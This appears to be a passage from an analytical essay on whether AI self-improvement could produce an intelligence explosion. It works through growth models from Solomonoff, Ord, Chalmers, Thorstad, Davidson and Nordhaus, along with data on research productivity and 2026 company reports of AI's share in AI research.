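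Solomonoff expected that ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a brain, would cost $100 million by about 2025, or $10,000 each. This was a good forecast, since chips that match Carlsmith's best guess of the brain's computing power now cost about $16,000. But self-improvement also requires programs that do research as well as people, and cheap hardware did not provide them. Solomonoff did not believe that improvement would become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually show where the equations stop being valid, and he predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

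Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells the idea with simpler numbers. Suppose that AI researchers run on the chips they improve, and that they need two years to double the speed of those chips. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

After four years the chips have doubled in speed infinitely many times.

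### When each doubling is harder than the last

This version assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Suppose instead that each one takes g times as much as the one before. The researchers still work twice as fast after each doubling, so the time needed changes by a factor of g/2. The total is

2 · (1 + g/2 + (g/2)² + …) = 4/(2 − g)

as long as g is below 2. With g = 1.2 the infinity arrives after five years instead of four, and with g = 1.9 after 40. At g = 2 every doubling takes two years, which is ordinary exponential growth. Above 2 the doublings take longer and longer.

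The best data on g come from the chip industry. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the research spending of some 40 chip companies and equipment makers, then divided the total by the wages of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could pay for. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years.

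Those 43 years contain about 21.5 doublings, so each doubling took g = 18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14 times as much research as the last. Counting only the spending most relevant to chip density gives an 8-fold rise and a g of 1.10, and counting only Intel and its rival AMD gives a 352-fold rise, but a g of still only 1.31. All three values of g are far below 2. With g = 1.14, the simple model reaches infinity after about 4.7 years.

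The slowdown implied by an 18-fold rise in research effort is less severe than it sounds, because density rose about three-million-fold over the same period. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* raises a similar objection to the word "harder" in the study's title, asking why anyone should be surprised that adding 32 million units of density takes more researchers than adding one. Chip research did become much less productive, but this alone would not stop the loop in Solomonoff's model.

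### Factories, tests and duplicated work

The model leaves out the time needed to build chip factories. A new leading-edge factory takes four to five years to build, which is longer than the whole series of doublings is supposed to last. If each generation of chips needs new factories, the second doubling cannot take only a year, however fast the researchers think.

Testing sets a similar limit. Suppose that each doubling of chip speed takes 24 months, with 18 spent on thinking and six on making and testing trial chips. Infinitely fast thinkers would still need six months for each doubling. After four years, chips would be 2⁸ = 256 times as fast, compared with four times at the usual rate. Growth would still be exponential, however, because the doubling time would stop shrinking at six months.

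A third omission is duplicated work. Doubling research capacity may produce less than twice the results, because some researchers try the same ideas. If each doubling of computing multiplies research output by h instead of 2, the time per doubling changes by a factor of g/h. With g = 1.14, the doublings keep getting shorter as long as h is above 1.14, so AI researchers could waste most of their extra capacity without stopping the acceleration. Factories and tests are therefore a more serious problem for a feedback loop that depends on better chips.

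### The exponent r

AI researchers could avoid the factories by improving software on the chips they already have. Recent models of this loop use the growth equation that Sandberg discusses, with r as the exponent:

dA/dt = k · A^r

Here A measures the efficiency of AI software and k is a constant. Ord derives r from two effects. Twice as many researchers produce 2^λ times as many results, where λ is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. Each doubling of A also makes further proportional gains 2^β times as hard to find. If the number of chips is fixed, the amount of AI labour is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets twice as many AI researchers run. Putting these together gives

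r = 1 + λ − β

As before, growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if the exponent is above 1. In the simple model, g = 2^β, so when λ = 1, g is below 2 exactly when r is above 1.

The table uses Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β for several fields and assumes that λ is 1. It shows what would happen if progress in each field increased research capacity in proportion, as it does in the model. Better corn does not do that, but the table shows how much the answer depends on the field.

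| Field | β | Research per doubling (g) | r | Doublings in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.2 | 1.15-fold | 1.8 | speed up |
| Market value of American firms | 0.9 | 1.9-fold | 1.1 | speed up slightly |
| Sales of American firms | 1.1 | 2.1-fold | 0.9 | slow down slightly |
| Productivity of the American economy | 3.4 | 11-fold | −1.4 | slow down sharply |
| Corn yields | 4.5 | 23-fold | −2.5 | slow down sharply |

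Machine intelligence would improve itself faster and faster if AI research resembles chip design, but chips are an exceptionally favourable case. If AI research resembles the economy as a whole, this self-improvement would gradually die out.

Even with r above 1, the explosion can still be slow. If A initially doubles every two years, its starting growth rate is ln 2 / 2 ≈ 0.35 a year, and it reaches infinity in 1/(0.35 · (r − 1)) years. This is about 3.6 years for r = 1.8 but 29 years for r = 1.1, which leaves plenty of time for other limits to take effect.

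### Chalmers and Thorstad

David Chalmers gave the best-known philosophical defence of runaway improvement in 2010. He argued that a more intelligent system should be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If people can build a machine that is 10% more intelligent than they are, it can build one that is 10% better again, and after about 73 generations intelligence has risen a thousandfold. This growth depends on the gains staying proportional. If they halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above the starting point.

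In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the assumption about how fast their intelligence would keep growing. Defenders of the hypothesis usually have in mind machines hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people, so they need rapid growth to continue until machines reach that level. For example, in a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad says that such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.

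Thorstad compares these models with a 1960 forecast that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The forecasters fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Such curves described population growth well for part of the twentieth century, but then birth rates fell. The United Nations projection he cites has the population leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

This is a good reason not to extend such a curve to the point where it becomes infinite, but a weaker reason to reject it altogether, because a model can fit a long period of accelerating growth and still fail before that point. Sandberg notes that economists often choose equations that exclude explosive growth because they consider it unrealistic. Its absence from their models is therefore weak evidence that it cannot happen.

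Thorstad also compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first and each later one takes longer to catch. As examples, he cites drug development and the 18-fold rise in research effort behind Moore's law. According to the *Summary* of his paper, even a small decline in research productivity becomes substantial as it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

That is true, but research capacity compounds too. At g = 1.14, the research needed for a doubling rises about 14-fold over 20 cycles, while the researchers become about a million times as fast. The chip industry is therefore a poor example for Thorstad. His case is stronger if AI research has a much higher g, as most fields in the table do, so defenders have to show that it doesn't.

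### Estimates for software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took up that task in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They define r differently from Ord, as the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. In Ord's notation this is λ/β, which would be 5 for chip density. The two versions of r have different values, but the threshold for both is 1.

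Few kinds of software have a record long enough to measure this. One is linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. One such estimate, discussed in response to the post *rebooting the singularity*, which presents a paper by Davidson and a co-author, has a 90% range of 0.82 to 2.42. The draft paper had misprinted the lower end as 0.082. The co-author and a critic quoted central values between about 1.1 and 1.7. Even the corrected range includes values at which the feedback loop would slow down as well as values at which it would explode.

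The same discussion also covered whether copies of an AI count as extra researchers. The critic pointed out that identical copies share the same blind spots, and that running ChatGPT five times does not make its ideas five times as good. The co-author replied with a thought experiment about copying a talented engineer called Ava. The copies could retrain and work on different projects, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept less talented people. The critic agreed that a few copies would help in proportion to their number, but expected each further copy to add less.

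Adding copies of an AI researcher would probably speed up some kinds of research more than others. Copies can easily divide up a list of independent experiments, but a field that needs a new idea gains less from thousands of researchers with the same habits. Developers can vary the copies' instructions and training, which would reduce this similarity by an unknown amount.

### Computing power for experiments

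Software researchers need computers for their experiments, even though they don't need a factory. If half of a research project's time is spent waiting for experiments to finish, then by the reasoning of Amdahl's law, infinitely fast AI researchers could only double the pace. Thorstad makes a general version of this argument, and the *Summary* puts it strongly, saying that a single bottleneck would halt an intelligence explosion. A bottleneck would stop the acceleration, but research could continue at the speed of the slowest step.

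Researchers can also partly make up for a shortage of computing power by choosing experiments more carefully, testing ideas on small models first, or making the software more efficient so that each experiment needs fewer operations. But work on transformers by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that some improvements show their value only at large scale, and small tests would miss them.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but they cannot in a second version, which accounts for the most important experiments having grown along with the largest models. Data from four companies are too few to decide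 between the two versions, and whether a software explosion occurs may depend on which is right.

Tom Davidson's co-author also defends a weaker form of the singularity hypothesis, which needs less extreme growth but would be nearly as worrying for safety. A bottleneck that limited the speed-up to tenfold would rule out unlimited acceleration, but it would still allow ten years of progress in one year.

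### Nordhaus's economic tests

If runaway improvement in machine intelligence were near, signs of it might appear in economic statistics. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for such signs in American data. He defined an economic singularity as growth of more than 20% a year.

Nordhaus starts from the point that an economy needs more than information. People need food, and producers need labour, energy and materials. The effect of cheaper computing on growth depends on how easily computers and software can replace these inputs. If replacement is easy enough, spending shifts towards the part of the economy that improves fastest, and overall growth accelerates. If it is difficult, even extremely cheap computing eventually makes little difference, because the other inputs limit production.

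In one simulation, he assumed that machines could replace workers fairly easily and that computers and software improved by 10% a year. Growth rose sharply after about 70 years. Wages rose too, even though nearly all income went to the owners of the machines, because total income grew so much that even labour's tiny share of it was worth more than before.

He then applied six tests, and four were negative or ambiguous. Productivity growth, for example, peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1% a year from 2000 to 2014, and faulty statistics did not seem to be hiding an acceleration. Two tests were weakly positive. The share of income going to owners of capital was rising by about half a percentage point a year, and information technology made up a growing share of capital. But simple extrapolation of either trend put the singularity about a century or more away.

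His data end by 2015, before the AI boom. His extrapolations are also hard to reconcile with his own model, in which growth looks ordinary for decades and then accelerates sharply. A straight line through the early years of his simulation would also have suggested a long wait. And a self-improvement loop inside a few AI companies could run for some time before it affected national statistics.

The most important of his tests is still negative, since American economic growth remains far below 20% a year. This shows that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI is beginning to speed up AI research.

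### Ord's theorem on generation time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if AI became slightly better at research every second. In practice, AI improves in rounds, because each system must be built before it can help build a better one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

If every round of improvement takes six months, only eight rounds fit into four years. Each round multiplies ability by a finite amount, however large, so ability is still finite at the end. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, such as a week or a second.

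Under Ord's theorem, ability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if infinitely many generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Generation times of 2, 1, ½ years and so on, each half the last, meet the first condition because they add up to four years. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, reaching about 14 years after a million generations.

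Growth without a singularity can still be extremely fast. Suppose each six-month round adds the square of the current ability. Starting from 2, ability rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million within two years. It eventually overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite. In the growth equation, however, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord thinks this has misled people who model the loop.

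Conversely, a singularity can be slow to arrive. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, all the rounds together take about 101 years. Ability becomes infinite by then even if the rounds add only 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, but it would improve very little for most of that century. Whether growth is mathematically infinite is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous or disruptive it would be.

Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, and finding a better way to train a large model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system, so the gains soon run out. He therefore thinks growth could plausibly accelerate at first as AI replaced human researchers, then settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off in an S-curve.

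This is a strong argument against taking "without limit" literally, but few people who expect an intelligence explosion believe in an infinity. The fourth premise requires only that improvement become too fast to stop. Ord himself warns that a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, even though it would not change the curve's shape.

His analysis also implies that the loop would be harder to detect. Growth in ability of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after fits a curve that never reaches a singularity, though many people would take it as the start of one. Measurements over a limited period cannot show whether a singularity will follow, because growth may change later. The choice of measure also matters. METR's time horizon could become infinite if an AI made no mistakes on one narrow kind of task, even if it remained worse than people at others.

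### AI's part in AI research in 2026

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic also said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, compared with a few per cent before February 2025.

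Anthropic made these statements about its own product, and it used its own models to rate who led the work. The share also cannot keep rising rapidly for long, because it cannot exceed 100%.

How much AI speeds up research depends on how long the remaining work takes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly. The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker indicator of the speed-up, because writing code takes only part of a researcher's time. AI could therefore do a large share of the work at Anthropic even though the company has found no sustained twofold acceleration of its progress. That finding is the company's own judgement, and it leaves room for a smaller speed-up.

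OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its AI agents completed successfully.

Outside evidence is scarce. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. This is only two cases, and stronger models have appeared since, but the rejections suggest that judging which results are worth having may be a bottleneck even when AI can do the rest.

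In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam finds no sign of one. On his reading, newer models have made no progress on a set of real research tasks from OpenAI. One company's tasks may not represent AI research in general, and scores may be flat because the remaining tasks are unusually hard.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives some support to Naam's view. The index rose steadily, without clearly accelerating, while AI went from writing very little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. But the index's scale could hide an acceleration in ability. Training compute also grew quickly throughout, so AI's own contribution to the rise is hard to isolate.

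In September Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He is right by Ord's definition, which includes cases in which people still do almost all the work and the gains soon taper off. The fourth premise requires a loop in which each improvement brings the next one sooner, and none of these measurements shows such a loop yet.
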